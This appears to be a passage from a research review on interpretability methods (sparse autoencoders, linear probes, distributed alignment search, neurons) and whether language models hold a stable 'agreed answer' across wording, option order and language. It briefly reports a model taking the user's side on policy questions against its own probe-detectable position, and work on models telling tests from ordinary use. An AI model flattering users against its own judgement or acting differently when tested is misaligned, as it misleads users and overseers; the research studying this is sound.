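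Editing single features also cannot rule out that the model encodes the answer across many features. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) removed sets of 16 to 54 features from Gemma-2-9B, which changed its true-or-false answers on 13 to 27% of statements, compared with 1% when they removed random features.

Another limitation is that the audited models are small. The 1-billion-parameter model answered 34% of FEVER questions correctly, when guessing would get 33%. A model this weak at a task may not form any assessment of the options for a feature to encode. The evidence that models evaluate options before they choose a letter comes mainly from models with 3 billion parameters or more.

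### Errors and agreed answers

The audit makes a good case that a sparse feature can predict errors, and even influence the answer letters, without reliably causing those errors. Nourbakhsh and colleagues looked for features that distinguish wrong answers from correct ones, but an agreed answer is a different target because it can be right or wrong.

The audit also records only the highest value in a span, which removes the information that would identify an answer. A feature might be active, with a strength of 3.1, at the end of whichever option the model favours. If the model favours oxide, and oxide moves from the end of the list to the beginning, the activity moves with it, but the highest value in the option block is still 3.1. It would also be 3.1 if the model favoured sulfide. The feature could predict errors only if its strength also varied with the model's confidence, so in the audit's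 data it would look like a confidence feature.

The audit would be unlikely to select a feature for one particular answer, such as oxide, because it requires evidence from at least two datasets and the feature would be relevant to only a few questions. The feature might also fail the text score, because it would be active mostly on chemistry questions. That filter makes sense when looking for a general cause of errors, but it could remove part of the evidence when looking for agreed answers.

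The same prompts would allow a more direct test. With three templates and four orders, each question has 12 versions in which the model answers with a letter alone. Averaging the logits for each option's content over these versions, whatever its letter, would identify the answer the model favours most. Researchers could then read each feature separately at the end of every option, check whether it singles out that answer in all 12 versions, and edit the feature at one option at a time. Consistent errors would again be the most useful cases, because the model's agreed answer then differs from the correct one.

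## Whether sparse features show more than linear probes

If a linear probe and a sparse feature both identify the option a model favours, they are not two independent pieces of evidence for a shared answer state, because both read the same activation and a single feature is itself a kind of linear probe. An SAE with a ReLU gives feature j the strength ReLU(w_j·r + b_j), where r is the activation. This strength is above a threshold such as 2 exactly when w_j·r + b_j is, so a linear probe with the same weights w_j could make the same decision. The best linear probe is therefore at least as accurate on the training data as the best single feature.

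This guarantee does not cover combinations of features. If one feature computes ReLU(x) and another computes ReLU(−x), where x is the position of an activation along some direction, their sum is |x|, which is not a linear function of the activation. A classifier that uses many features can therefore detect some patterns that a linear probe misses, but it loses any information that the SAE fails to encode.

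Supporters of SAEs expect other advantages. An SAE finds its directions without labels, so it cannot have learned them from an answer key. Its features have descriptions, which might help researchers notice that a classifier relies on, for example, the length of the options. A classifier that uses a few meaningful features might also overfit less when training examples are scarce, mislabelled or unlike the test data.

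Sparse features are learned without labels, but this advantage shrinks once researchers use labels to pick the best feature. Suppose 16,000 features give random scores to 50 correct and 50 wrong answers. Each feature's AUROC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, but the best of the 16,000 would reach about 0.73 by luck. On new questions, its AUROC would fall back to about 0.5. This objection applies less to the Phi-3 feature for correct answers, because that feature came from a study of sycophancy.

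### A search across 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for these advantages in 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. The tasks included predicting whether a headline had appeared on a front page, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether the answer to a science question was correct. The last of these is close to the candidate-answer probes of Yu and colleagues. The main experiments used activations from the last token in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

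For each task, the researchers compared every feature's average strength on "yes" examples with its average on "no" examples. They kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences and trained a logistic regression on them. The competing methods, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks, used the activations directly.

Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a researcher who uses validation data to choose one method per task, and measured whether adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to the options improved results on test data. This avoids comparing the best of many SAE probes with a single baseline, which would favour SAEs by chance. With plenty of balanced data, the simulated researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

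The researchers then made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, or by letting one class make up from 5% to 95% of the data. SAE probes did not improve results on average in either setting, although the simulated researcher sometimes chose them for up to 40 tasks. When the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels, SAE probes also showed no benefit in a direct comparison with logistic regression.

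An agreed answer has to hold when conditions change, so the most relevant test is whether probes still work on a different type of text. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on ordinary examples from eight tasks and tested them on altered ones, for example with text in another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

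Readable features did help investigate this failure. For three of the tasks, one language model described the eight most useful features and another ranked them by relevance. When the task was to detect the phrase "living room", a feature for mentions of living rooms came first and one for materials in scientific experiments came last. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on altered examples by 0.024 in this task and 0.052 in another, so irrelevant features explain part of the failure. Another cause may be that a feature with an accurate English description does not respond to the same idea in another language.

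Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to find spurious correlations and poor labels in datasets, but simple methods without SAEs gave similar results.

These results make it hard to assume that a sparse feature will be more robust than a linear probe. However, they are averaged over 113 tasks, so there could still be an unusually good feature for the option a model favours. The labels in these tasks also came from the datasets rather than the model's own choices. A study that reports such a feature should also report how well a linear probe does on the same activations and altered prompts.

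### One feature against one probe

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino made this comparison on a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. Earlier researchers had found features in a small Gemma model that distinguish entities the model can recall facts about from those it can't, and Vicentino looked for the same pattern in Qwen.

| Method | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best single sparse feature, layer 31 | 0.814 | 0.731–0.898 |
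| Logistic regression probe, layer 32 | 0.887 | 0.823–0.941 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.859 | not given |

Vicentino calls the feature statistically indistinguishable from the probes and says that it contributes interpretability rather than better classification. The overlapping intervals could also occur if the probe were much better, so they do not show that the methods are equally good. An interval for the difference between their scores on the same examples would be more informative. Still, there is no evidence in this result that the sparse feature found anything the probe missed.

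Steering along a single feature did not improve the match between the model's refusals and its knowledge. Removing 200 features, or 0.3% of the dictionary, had a much larger effect, exceeding that of random sets of 200 by 4 to 8 standard deviations. But the removal made the model invent more answers. When Claude graded the answers about known entities, the incorrect share had risen from 62% to 77%, and the correct share had fallen from 8% to zero. As in the Gemma 3 audit, a larger effect than that of random features shows that the features influence the model, but it doesn't show what they do, and here it doesn't establish that they control when the model admits ignorance.

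### Consistency among multiple-choice answers

Sparse features clearly outperformed raw activations in one experiment on multiple-choice questions. In *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) wanted to improve on majority voting, in which a model answers a question several times and the most common answer wins. They reasoned that an answer should count for less if the responses behind it have very different activations, because the model may have reached it incoherently.

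Their method gives each answer a the score

V(a) = λ × consistency(a) + (1 − λ) × frequency(a)

where frequency is the share of responses that give the answer and λ lies between 0 and 1. Consistency is the average similarity between the activations of the n responses that give it:

consistency(a) = Σ sim(rᵢ, rⱼ) / [n(n − 1)], over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two activations, (rᵢ·rⱼ) / (‖rᵢ‖ ‖rⱼ‖). The dense version compares residual vectors directly, while the sparse version first passes them through an SAE encoder and compares the resulting lists of feature strengths.

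Suppose seven of twelve responses give oxide, with a consistency of 0.80, and five give sulfide, with a consistency of 0.95. If λ is 0.6, oxide scores 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 7/12 = 0.71, and sulfide scores 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 5/12 = 0.74. The method selects sulfide, although a majority vote would select oxide.

Jiang and colleagues tested four models on CommonsenseQA, MMLU, the medical benchmark MedMCQA and the sentence-completion benchmark HellaSwag. Each model wrote 6 or 12 short explanations per question, each ending in an answer letter, and the researchers recorded the activation just before that letter. They chose λ and the layer using half the data and tested on the other half. The results cover only questions on which a model gave different answers, since otherwise every method gives the same answer.

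Another baseline compared the written responses instead of the model's activations, using a separate language model to estimate how strongly one response implies another. The table shows majority voting's accuracy in percent and the other methods' gains in percentage points.

| Model | Majority vote | Text baseline | Dense version | Sparse version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9 | +1.06 | +1.84 | +1.73 |
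| Gemma 2 2B | 44.7 | +0.84 | +0.89 | +1.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.6 | +1.07 | +1.32 | +1.40 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52.3 | +0.55 | +0.76 | +0.89 |

Both versions gained between 0.8 and 1.8 points. The dense version did slightly better in Llama and the sparse version slightly better in the Gemma models, but these differences are too small to favour either. The text baseline achieved more than half of the gain in every model, so much of the useful signal may also be in the written explanations. The gains would be smaller on a full benchmark, because many questions produce only one answer. If half did, a gain of 1.8 points would shrink to 0.9.

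The two versions differed much more in a second test. Jiang and colleagues took questions on which the twelve responses split six to six or five to seven between two answers. They had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 judge which group of responses was more coherent, and counted how often it picked the group with the higher consistency. Guessing would match the judge half of the time. The ranges in the table cover the four models.

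| Dataset | Text baseline | Dense version | Sparse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 51–63% | 60–73% | 90–95% |
| HellaSwag | 55–62% | 45–65% | 85–96% |
| MedMCQA | 45–53% | 47–64% | 88–99% |
| MMLU | 49–57% | 48–58% | 82–93% |

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the sparse version does well because only about 100 of the more than 10,000 features are active at this token, so two responses with similar active features would draw on similar concepts. This is the best evidence that an SAE can make a property of activations easier to see. The SAE cannot have added information about the responses, but it may have removed variation that dominates the cosine similarity between the dense vectors. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* cites an earlier finding that a few dimensions with unusually large values can dominate cosine similarity. Subtracting the average activation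 or rescaling each dimension before comparing the dense vectors would show whether a simpler correction works as well.

Coherence, as the judge assesses it, appears only weakly related to correctness when the vote is close. For Llama on MMLU, the sparse version agreed with the judge in 92.8% of cases and the dense version in 48.3%. Because there were only two groups to choose from, the two versions must have preferred different groups in at least 44.5% of cases, yet they improved accuracy by similar amounts. The comparison is not exact because the accuracy test used tuned layers and also counted frequency.

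The match also does not show that the model encodes an agreed answer, because consistency compares responses only with others that reached the same answer. If the activations before "oxide" have an average similarity of 0.9 to one another, they might also have a similarity of 0.9 to those before "sulfide", in which case the similarity would come from the shared question and template. Evidence for a code specific to oxide would require activations to be more similar within each answer than between answers.

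The conditions were also very similar. The prompts gave different instructions for reasoning, such as "briefly justify your reasoning process", but presented the question and options identically. Oxide would always have had the same letter, and the researchers read the activation just before the model wrote that letter. Similar activations might therefore encode the letter D rather than oxide itself. Jiang and colleagues also point out that a model's activations can be consistent when its answer is systematically wrong, so at best their measure detects agreement.

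### Distributed alignment search

*MIB* compares methods by how well they find the part of an activation that holds one variable, such as the position of the winning option or the output letter. Replacing that part should change the model's output as expected for that variable.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a part directly from interventions. It takes a base prompt and a source prompt and copies only a small subspace from the source activation into the base activation:

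r_patched = r_base + QQᵀ(r_source − r_base)

The columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts Q until the patched model gives the output that the variable predicts.

The silicon question with shuffled letters shows how the prediction separates the winner's position from the output letter. Its four options have the letters C, A, D and B, in order, and the correct answer, oxide, is B. The source prompt is another question with ordinary letters, in which the third option, C, wins. If Q captures the winner's position, the patched model should choose the third silicon option and output D. If Q captures the output letter, the model should output C. An answer of B would mean the patch had no effect.

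Wong and colleagues patched along directions that predict a label, while distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a subspace where patching changes the output. DAS can succeed too easily. If the subspace is the whole activation space, the patch copies the entire source activation. A convincing result therefore needs a small subspace that also works on new prompts.

Sparse features allow a similar intervention. The experimenter selects a set S of features and transfers their strengths:

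r_patched = r_base + Σ [f_j(source) − f_j(base)] d_j, over all j in S

Here d_j is the direction of feature j. If an SAE had isolated the winner's position in a few features, this patch should work about as well as DAS. Across its tasks, *MIB* found that DAS performed best and that SAE features were no better than "neurons", its term for the raw coordinates of the activation.

DAS does better partly because its training uses the desired outputs of the interventions. The tie between SAEs and raw coordinates counts more against SAEs, because there is no reason to expect an arbitrary set of coordinates to represent concepts. The features may still carry the variables, since a variable could be spread over many features or partly lost in the reconstruction error.

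Later entries to the benchmark also suggest that linear subspaces have limits. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), methods that used non-linear functions or small neural networks during training improved substantially at locating variables. The model might therefore represent an agreed answer that does not lie along one sparse feature or in one linear subspace. But a flexible method, like a non-linear probe, can construct a variable that the model does not compute.

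### Features that change with the dictionary

SAE features often do not reappear when someone retrains the SAE from a different random starting point, although features that belong to the model should. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* cites a comparison by Paulo and Belrose in which two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, trained on the same data, shared only about 30% of their features.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that in several models the most important features were less stable across runs than features drawn at random, the opposite of what one would expect. It measured a feature's importance by how much the model's predictions suffered without it, and counted two features as a match if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no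 match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

The cause is massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions and at a few tokens. They can make a single direction v account for up to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer. Suppose this component has size s. An SAE can represent it with one feature of strength s along v. It can also use two features of strength s/√2, with directions that lean to either side of v:

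(s/√2) × (v + u)/√2 + (s/√2) × (v − u)/√2 = s × v

The vector u can be any unit vector perpendicular to v, so each training run can produce a different pair of features. Removing one of the two leaves (s/2) × (v − u). This halves the original component along v and adds a large one along −u. The model's predictions get worse, so the feature looks important, although it is an accident of training.

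TopK SAEs are prone to this because they limit the number of active features but not their strengths. The two features' strengths add up to √2 × s, compared with s for the single feature, so a penalty on total strength favours the single feature. Adding such a penalty in GPT-2 meant that 94.9% of the top 50 features reappeared, up from 6.4%.

This problem may matter less for features that predict answers, because researchers usually select those by their link with correctness rather than by the damage from removing them. Also, the dominant direction in Llama 3.1 8B accounts for 97% of the variance but only 3% when the first token is left out, and answers appear much later in the prompt. The two Gemma 2 models in the study are also exceptions, with 87% and 92% of their top 50 features reappearing. But features are still unstable in general. Only 44 to 68% of the features in a dictionary had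 a match, even after a correction for the dominant direction.

Experiments with artificial data can show whether unstable features are also wrong, because the true directions are known. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) built activations from a known dictionary and trained several kinds of SAE on them. With about 3,000 true directions, the directions in a TopK SAE had an average cosine of 0.98 with the true ones. With about 12,000, the average was 0.18. Across the experiments, methods whose dictionaries agreed more between runs also tended to recover the true directions better, with a correlation of 0.90. Agreement between runs is a useful check, but it doesn't establish that a feature represents the model's answer, because two dictionaries can also agree on a feature for the letter D.

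An SAE can find the right directions but estimate their strengths poorly. Its encoder estimates all the strengths in one step. When Choi and colleagues kept a ReLU SAE's dictionary of 3,000 directions fixed and optimised the strengths separately for each activation, the correlation with the true strengths rose from 0.83 to 0.98. If a feature for the favoured option is inactive under one condition, the encoder may have missed a signal. Choi and colleagues therefore propose a method that optimises the strengths throughout training. On real vision and language models, it improved agreement between runs by 17.6% for directions and 35.9% for strengths, relative to the average of six kinds of SAE.

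Groups of features may be more reliable than single ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* cites work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which individual features often failed to reappear but the subspaces they spanned largely did. This would favour claiming that a subspace, rather than a single "correct answer" feature, represents the agreed answer. A probe or DAS can find such a subspace without a dictionary.

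### Probe directions without a matching feature

A successful probe may not correspond to any single feature. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a different subject, a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use. In an exploratory analysis of a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, the SAE feature closest to a probe's direction had a cosine similarity with it of only 0.198. The best of 16,000 random directions in the model's 1,152-dimensional space would reach about 0.12.

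If a probe's direction is an equal mixture of k perpendicular features, its cosine with each is 1/√k. A cosine of 0.2 could mean that the direction mixes 25 such features, that it lies mostly outside the dictionary, or that the probe learned it from accidental properties of its training data. Low similarity alone therefore cannot show whether the problem lies in the probe or the dictionary.

Most of the features that differed strongly between tests and ordinary use seemed to follow formatting. One of them distinguished casual writing from benchmark-style writing but hardly separated tests from ordinary use. On casual prompts, its average strength was 44.6 for tests and 46.6 for one set from ordinary use. On benchmark-style prompts, it averaged 1.6 for tests and 1.0 for a comparable set from ordinary use. A similar comparison for answers would need prompts in which the favoured content and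 the format vary independently.

### The return to individual neurons

SAEs became popular partly because individual neurons seemed to respond to too many unrelated things. A neuron here is a hidden unit of a feedforward block, though *MIB* uses the word for raw coordinates. On each token, a neuron adds its strength times one fixed vector to the residual stream. A sparse feature contributes to an SAE's reconstruction in the same way, but neurons are part of the model, so training a new SAE does not change them.

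Recent work has weakened the case against using neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer, although the two seem unrelated. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once, and a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

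In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, without training a classifier. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a weakness that SAE features share. The neurons steered the models about as well as trained methods did.

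Researchers still disagree about how few neurons a model needs. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 models. Larger Gemma 3 models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token, falling from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

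None of these neuron studies tested for an agreed answer. Shone and Dunlap found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, most of which represent related concepts. If the same is true of a preference for oxide, a readable list of neurons could help explain how the model produces it. A linear probe would still be the simpler way to measure the neurons' combined effect on the residual stream.

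## Whether the signal survives changes of wording, order and language

If a model has a single code for its agreed answer, a probe trained on English prompts should also work on French ones without retraining. High accuracy from a separate probe in each language is not enough to establish a single code, as a two-dimensional example shows.

### Why separate probes can mislead

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and a probe must distinguish the option a model favours from one it rejects. The table shows two imaginary models. In both, the English probe uses only the first coordinate, with weights (1, 0), and the French probe uses only the second, with weights (0, 1).

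| | Model with two codes | Model with one code |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured and rejected option, English | (2, 0) and (−2, 0) | (2, 2) and (−2, −2) |
| Favoured and rejected option, French | (0, 2) and (0, −2) | (2, 2) and (−2, −2) |
| English probe's scores on the French options | 0 and 0 | 2 and −2 |

Each probe separates the options perfectly in its own language, and the two probe directions are at right angles in both models. The English probe also separates the two French options perfectly in the model with one code, but gives them the same score in the model with two codes. Training could still produce different probes for the one-code model if the second coordinate were noisier in English and the first noisier in French. The angle between two probes is therefore a poor guide to whether the code is shared.

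Training on both languages together doesn't solve the problem, because a probe with weights (1, 1) would succeed in both languages and in both models. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of probes for truth, similarly recommends scoring one frozen direction across conditions, and reporting its scores beside those of refitted probes, before concluding that a representation has changed.

A transfer test can only rule out cues that change between its conditions. If oxide is the last option in both the English and the French prompt, a probe that detects the last option will transfer perfectly. The letter shuffle by Wong and colleagues was more informative because the winning option's position no longer matched its letter.

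### Changes of wording

Probes for truth seem to depend more on the task in a prompt than on its wording. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared probes trained on the same statements with and without an instruction to judge correctness. On factual recall, the two directions were almost at right angles, and probes trained without the instruction did not transfer consistently to prompts that had it. On arithmetic, accuracy fell but did not collapse. But probes trained under differently worded instructions pointed in very similar directions.

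Rewording a single instruction is a fairly mild test. A stronger test would be to train a probe on prompts where the model has to choose an option, then apply it to prompts where the model only reads the options or has to judge someone else's answer. Changing the statements can also be a mild test. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple facts still worked when "and" or "or" joined two statements, although on several topics they did worse with "or".

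Both studies concern truth rather than the model's choice, so they show how well such codes can transfer, but not that the model has one for an agreed answer.

### Changes of option order

Changing the order of the options can separate the answer a model outputs from the one it favours overall. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes a question asking Phi-3 Mini what type of energy a radiator gives off. The model answered A in four different orders, and so chose heat, electrical, solar and light energy once each. Counting the orders each answer wins gives a four-way tie. But in the three orders where heat was not option A, heat still had 0.32 to 0.44 of the probability, and almost all the rest went to whichever option was A. Averaging the logits would therefore make heat the agreed answer. A probe for this agreed answer should pick heat in all four orders, while a probe for the output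 should pick whichever option is listed first.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, examined how option order affects an intervention. They gave Qwen3-32B logical reasoning questions from the ReClor dataset, together with rewrites that paraphrased the text, changed its grammar or inserted irrelevant material. A rewrite failed if the model answered the original question correctly and the rewrite incorrectly. The researchers compared the output c of the attention block in layer 54 of 64, at the last token of the prompt:

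d = c(original) − c(rewrite)

Adding d to the rewrite's attention output makes it equal to the original's, while the other inputs to the remaining layers still come from the rewrite. The failure counts as rescued if this restores the correct answer.

A rescue may occur only because d pushes the model towards the correct letter. In an earlier trial, the researchers relabelled the options of one question so that its correct letter changed from D to B, and the old correction made the model answer D. They therefore also tried random directions and directions borrowed from other questions with the same correct letter, which they call same-letter donors. They matched all the changes in size.

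Hu and colleagues then presented the questions in four orders by rotating the options. The main comparison covers 189 questions whose original version the model answered correctly in every order, so it chose the same answer content each time. The table shows how many failures each kind of direction rescued. The totals for donors and random directions are larger because each failure had four donors and four random directions.

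| Orders included | Question's own direction | Same-letter donors | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 16 of 37 | 10 of 148 | 0 of 148 |
| Only the three changed orders | 8 of 22 | 5 of 88 | 0 of 88 |

When the order was changed, a question's own direction rescued 36% of failures, compared with 6% for same-letter donors. This suggests that the direction contains more than a push towards a letter. But the sample is very small, with 22 failures from only 15 questions. Even if the failures were independent, a 95% interval for the 36% would run from about 20% to 57%. Hu and colleagues had decided to treat the result for each type of rewrite as exploratory unless at least 20 questions failed, and none of the three types reached that number.

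The experiment also does not test whether one direction works in every order, because the researchers recomputed d each time. A direct test would be to compute d in one order and apply it unchanged in another. In the closest test they ran, they took the attention output for the original question in its original order and inserted it into a run with a changed order. The model then chose the letter that had been correct in the original order in 24.8% of 1,614 cases, compared with 0.5% without the replacement. The inserted output seems to contain a good deal of information about the letter, although the replacement was typically about five times as large as the usual correction.

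Dependence on the letter is unsurprising so late in the network and so close to the answer. It is at most weak evidence against a shared code in earlier layers or at the ends of the options, where Wong and colleagues found signals that came before the output letter.

The failures also depended on the order of the options. Of the 32 rewrites that caused at least one failure, 28 did so in only one order and none did so in all four. For most of these rewrites, the model therefore still ranked the correct content first in the other three orders. A probe trained on the model's output in one order would label such a case as a changed answer, but a probe for the agreed answer should not. In the Gemma 3 audit, the effects of sparse features on the answer were also unstable across orders and templates.

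### Private opinions under different requests

Questions without a correct answer let researchers study a model's preference without confusing it with truth. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, used 220 such questions on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and the authority of AI systems. One was whether governments should cancel student debt. They first made each model choose between two opposing positions, and treated its usual choice over six attempts as its own position.

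In new conversations, the models were given one of the two positions and asked to argue for it, help a user who leaned towards it think the question through, or advise a user who had to act on the decision. The task for linear probes on three open-weight models was to predict whether the position in the prompt was the one the model preferred. Because the label came from the model's own choice, this is closer to a test of an agreed answer than most probes for correctness are.

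Ministral 14B almost always took the side the user leaned towards on public policy, yet a probe identified the model's own side with 0.88 accuracy, against a baseline of 0.53. A probe trained on one type of request also worked on the other two, and the directions fitted to the three types of request were similar.

Accuracy carried over across subjects, but the fitted directions differed. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that the models make the same kind of judgement in every subject, even though no single direction represents it in all of them. However, when they trained a probe on four subjects, its single direction also worked on the fifth. A simpler possibility, suggested by the imaginary model with one code, is that the separately fitted directions differ only because each subject makes a different part of the same signal easiest to read.

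The transferable signal could also partly reflect a general assistant persona rather than the model's own preference, as Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge. A probe might detect which position a typical assistant would favour without detecting this particular model's choice. Probing two models on questions where they disagree would help here too. The evidence on wording is also narrow, because each type of request used a single English template.

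A stable signal can have different effects under different requests. The researchers steered the models against their own positions while the models were helping a user think through a question. Qwen3.8-27B went from an average of 1.29 points in favour of its own side to 1.76 points against it, on a scale that runs to 4 points in each direction. When the task was to argue for a given position, the same steering left all three models arguing for it at nearly full strength. A probe could therefore find the same preference under both requests even though that preference influences the answer under only one.

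### Commitment directions

An answer already in the conversation can influence later answers through a direction that many questions share. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) tested this on 22 models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. Each conversation contained two yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?". Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to the first question and measured how much this changed the log-odds of the model answering "Yes" to the second.

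The commitment direction of question q is the difference between the residual vectors at the inserted answer:

d_q = r(after "Yes") − r(after "No")

To find what different questions have in common, Armstrong averaged these directions over questions from other subjects and scaled the average to length 1. Calling the result g, each direction splits into a shared part and a remainder:

d_q = (d_q·g) g + remainder

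If d_q is (3, 1) and g is (1, 0), the shared part is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 1). Researchers can then add each part separately to a conversation in which the first answer was "No" and measure how much of the effect of "Yes" it reproduces.

In the 19 instruction-tuned models, adding the whole of d_q at one layer reproduced 13 to 87% of the effect, while adding the remainder alone reproduced between −3 and 16%. A small effect from the remainder is not always informative. In Qwen3-32B the whole direction reproduced only 13%, so there was little effect to divide between the shared part and the remainder, and in Gemma-2-27B the remainder reproduced slightly more than the shared part. The stronger evidence comes from removing g across a range of layers. This left at most 17% of the effect in every model, while removing a random direction usually left nearly all of it.

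This is good evidence for a shared code, but the code represents a general "yes" or "no". The same g applies to questions about chess, tomatoes and politicians, so it cannot specify which answer the "yes" refers to. It is more like an output letter than a specific answer such as "oxide". Information specific to one answer would have to be in the remainder, which had much less influence. Armstrong also supplied the first answers, so the direction reflects the answer in the transcript, whether or not the model would have chosen it.

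The later layers used this information differently depending on the prompt. A first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely in only 12% of question pairs when Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had to answer as a survey respondent, but in 81% when the system prompt called it a helpful assistant. Under both prompts, the similarity between two questions' directions predicted how the first answer would affect the second. The geometry of a signal can thus remain informative while its effect on the output reverses, so an intervention may not transfer even if a probe does.

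### Features shared across languages

Sparse features offer another way to look for a code that stays the same across languages. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) gave five small models the same school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved in all six languages, which left between 60 and 202 of the 250.

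They trained two SAEs at each selected layer. The plain one was trained only to reconstruct activations, so its loss did not reward overlap between languages. The other had an additional contrastive loss that favored similar features for activations from the same problem and different features for activations from different problems. Both kept at most 128 features active at a time. The table shows the share of those 128 features active in both languages of a pair, with ranges across layers.

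| Model | Plain SAE | SAE with contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% | 85–94% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11–62% | 16–67% |
| Qwen3 4B | 13–51% | 24–69% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% | 1–17% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 1–17% | 9–39% |

Only the plain SAE results show how much sharing appears when the SAE isn't trained to produce it. The contrastive loss changes the SAE's dictionary but not the language model, so the higher figures for Qwen and Phi do not mean that those models became more consistent. An SAE could satisfy this loss by picking out anything that identifies a problem, such as its numbers.

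Gemma's overlap of around 90% is weaker evidence for a common code than it appears, because the same features can be active in two languages without being interchangeable. Bogdanov and Huang replaced the strengths of the shared features in one language with their strengths in another, while keeping the SAE's reconstruction error. At layer 15 of Gemma, where 96.5% of the features overlapped, this changed the most likely next token in 63% of cases. The test is demanding because it alters more than 120 features at once, but it shows that two activations can contain nearly the same features at strengths that lead to different predictions.

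Much of Gemma's overlap may also depend little on the particular problem. In a control experiment, values from a different problem in the same language disturbed the output about as much as values from the same problem in another language. Features that are active on almost any mathematical reasoning would produce this result, but they would not identify an answer.

Training for overlap did not reliably make the features more interchangeable either. The contrastive SAE caused less disturbance per shared feature than the plain one in all 25 Qwen layers, but in none of the 16 Gemma layers and only 14 of the 37 layers in Llama and Phi, even though the similarity between languages increased at nearly every layer. Similar activations are therefore weak evidence that a model uses them in the same way.

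The most consistently shared features marked steps in the reasoning, the ends of sentences and the verb that introduces the answer. These features could signal that an answer is coming, but not which one. Some overlap is also likely in mathematics because numbers, unlike words such as "oxide", usually look the same in all six languages.

Llama's outputs agreed because the study kept only problems with six correct solutions. Despite its low overlap, the model may use the same code for English and French, since a dictionary might split one underlying direction into an English feature and a French one. A linear probe trained to read the favoured answer in English and applied unchanged to French would avoid this splitting.

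### Early agreement during reasoning

When a model reasons in writing, its answer may look stable before the model has settled on it. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) saved the full text of models' reasoning, cut copies of it short at many points, and asked for the model's current answer at each one. Because they added the requests only to the copies, the requests did not affect the original reasoning.

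One experiment compared two wordings of the request on the same portions of reasoning, using two models and three sets of competition mathematics problems. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% of the time in the final third. Their overall accuracy differed by less than a percentage point, so neither wording was simply worse. If the models had already settled on an answer, right or wrong, both wordings should usually have produced it.

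Asking repeatedly in the same wording can hide this instability. On one problem, a model answered 37 in ten successive tests before its reasoning reached the correct answer, 46. Across 1,500 attempts at problems from the MATH500 benchmark, Mo and colleagues looked for the first point where three successive answers matched without any sign of hesitation. Such a point appeared in 1,477 attempts, but the answer at that point was correct only 50.5% of the time. Accuracy after the complete reasoning was 90.7%.

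The model had not settled on most of its early wrong answers. Two annotators examined 134 cases, taken from a separate run, in which the model gave the same wrong answer in succession. They judged that it had settled on that answer in 24.6% of the cases, that it had not yet reached a conclusion in 56.7%, and that the format of the request had caused the error in the remaining 18.7%.

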